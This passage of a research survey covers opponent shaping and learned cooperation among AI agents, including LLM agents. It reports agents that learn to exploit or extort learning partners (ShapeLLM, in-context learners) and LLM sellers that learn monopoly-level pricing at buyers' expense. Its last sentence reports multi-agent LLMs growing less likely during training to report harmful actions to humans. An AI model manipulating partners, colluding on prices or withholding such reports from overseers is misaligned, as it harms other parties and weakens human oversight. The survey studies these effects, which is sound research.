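Advantage Alignment needs $A^2_t$, the partner's advantage, throughout training, though the trained agent acts only on its own observations. A single developer that trains both agents has this information. Two companies whose agents negotiate with each other may not want to share it, because it shows how much each side values a deal. In Trust-and-Split, an agent could work out its partner's payoffs from the hands and proposals revealed after each round, but few real negotiations end with both sides revealing this information.

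Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that opponent shaping does not always require access to the partner's rewards. Their method, DUOS, trains one network to update another, which is the agent's policy. The first network trains over many simulated games against copies of itself, ordinary learners and fixed strategies. After training, it stays fixed and updates the policy using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent has seen.

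In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner paired with DUOS ended up cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. In replays where DUOS used its final policy, unchanged, from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in 14%. The learner's cooperation therefore came from the way DUOS's policy changed over time, not from the final policy alone. DUOS reached almost complete mutual cooperation with a copy of itself.

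DUOS has worked only with small networks in simple games. In a grid game with more states, it learned a rule almost the same as ordinary learning. The researchers left Advantage Alignment out of their comparison because it failed their test for reproducing earlier results.

### ShapeLLM can help or exploit

ShapeLLM applies opponent shaping to language models without using the partner's rewards or parameters. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained it as follows:

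1. The shaper plays 20 rounds against an ordinary learner.
2. The learner updates its policy from those rounds, but the shaper does not.
3. They repeat this until they have played five such episodes. The shaper's prompt includes the last pair of moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred.
4. The shaper then updates its policy to increase its total payoff over all five episodes.

The shaper's return includes rounds played after the partner has learned, so the shaper can discover which of its moves lead to better behaviour from the partner later. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

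| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Stag Hunt, the shaper's best outcome was also its partner's best, and the pair learned to hunt stag together. In the other games, the shaper used the same ability to exploit its partner. Whether shaping helps the partner therefore depends on the shaper's incentives.

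The Prisoner's Dilemma result is striking because the partner could have earned at least 1 by defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less, and reduced its cooperation slowly towards the end. By then, the partner may have defected so rarely that it had almost no experience showing that defecting earned more.

Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model with 2 billion parameters, and its moves were single words or letters. The shapers also faced only ordinary learners, so the results do not show what two shapers would do to each other.

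### Independent learners with varied partners

Independent learners can also learn to cooperate without a shaping term. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models to play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model based its moves on the whole game so far and learned from its own reward with a standard method. It played half its games against another learner and half against fixed partners with randomly chosen strategies, without being told which kind of partner it had.

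These agents learned to cooperate. They learned to defect if they trained only with each other, or if they knew from the start who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps:

1. An agent that meets many unknown partners learns to work out each one's strategy during the game and adapt to it.
2. This makes the agent open to extortion. A partner can reward it for cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating, while taking the larger share.
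3. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthens the cooperation.

The researchers tested each step separately. A new agent learned to extort a fixed agent that adapted during the game, and when two extorting agents then trained together, they became cooperative.

This result is an exception to the pattern in Piche and colleagues' games, although it came from small networks with no prior knowledge of language. Piche and colleagues' agents also met varied partners, namely their own earlier versions, yet they became greedy without the added term. Earlier versions of one model probably differ from each other much less than randomly chosen strategies do.

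Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, also found that the training partner matters for language models that set prices. Two sellers earn the most together if both charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other. A small Qwen model that trained with copies of itself settled near the competitive price and did not respond to its rival's prices. When it trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices at about the monopoly level.

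That agent had learned to cooperate but not to reciprocate. When Tran and Yu paired it with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, and the cut was profitable. The selfish agents that learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment partner may have the same weakness. Agents trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts. In four of nine runs, this was enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable when an agent played a copy of itself. A price war would have worked better against that rival, but the agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses and never learned to use it.

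In this market, the greedy outcome is also better for buyers, because two sellers that cooperate with each other do so at the buyers' expense.

### More than two agents

Advantage Alignment extends to larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives agent $i$ the credit

$$C^i_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^i_k\Big) A^j_t$$

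The agent now needs the advantages of every other agent during training. The sum over past rounds is the same for all of them, so the formula does not distinguish agents that helped from agents that did harm. If one greedy agent makes the sum negative, the added term discourages choices that benefit any of the others, including those that have always cooperated. Duque and colleagues nevertheless report strong results in Commons Harvest, where several agents share the apples.

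When one developer owns all the agents, it can give them a common reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained up to nine copies of a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires the others, they communicate through a message board, and all receive the same credit for the result. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent.

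Much of the gain came from extra computation. Across the benchmarks, a single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the improvement, but took roughly three times as long. In separate tests of collective action, training did not make the agents uniformly more cooperative, and their behaviour depended on the incentives and on whether anyone enforced cooperation. When Zarov and colleagues tested how the agents treated people outside the organisation, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely during training to report such actions to humans.
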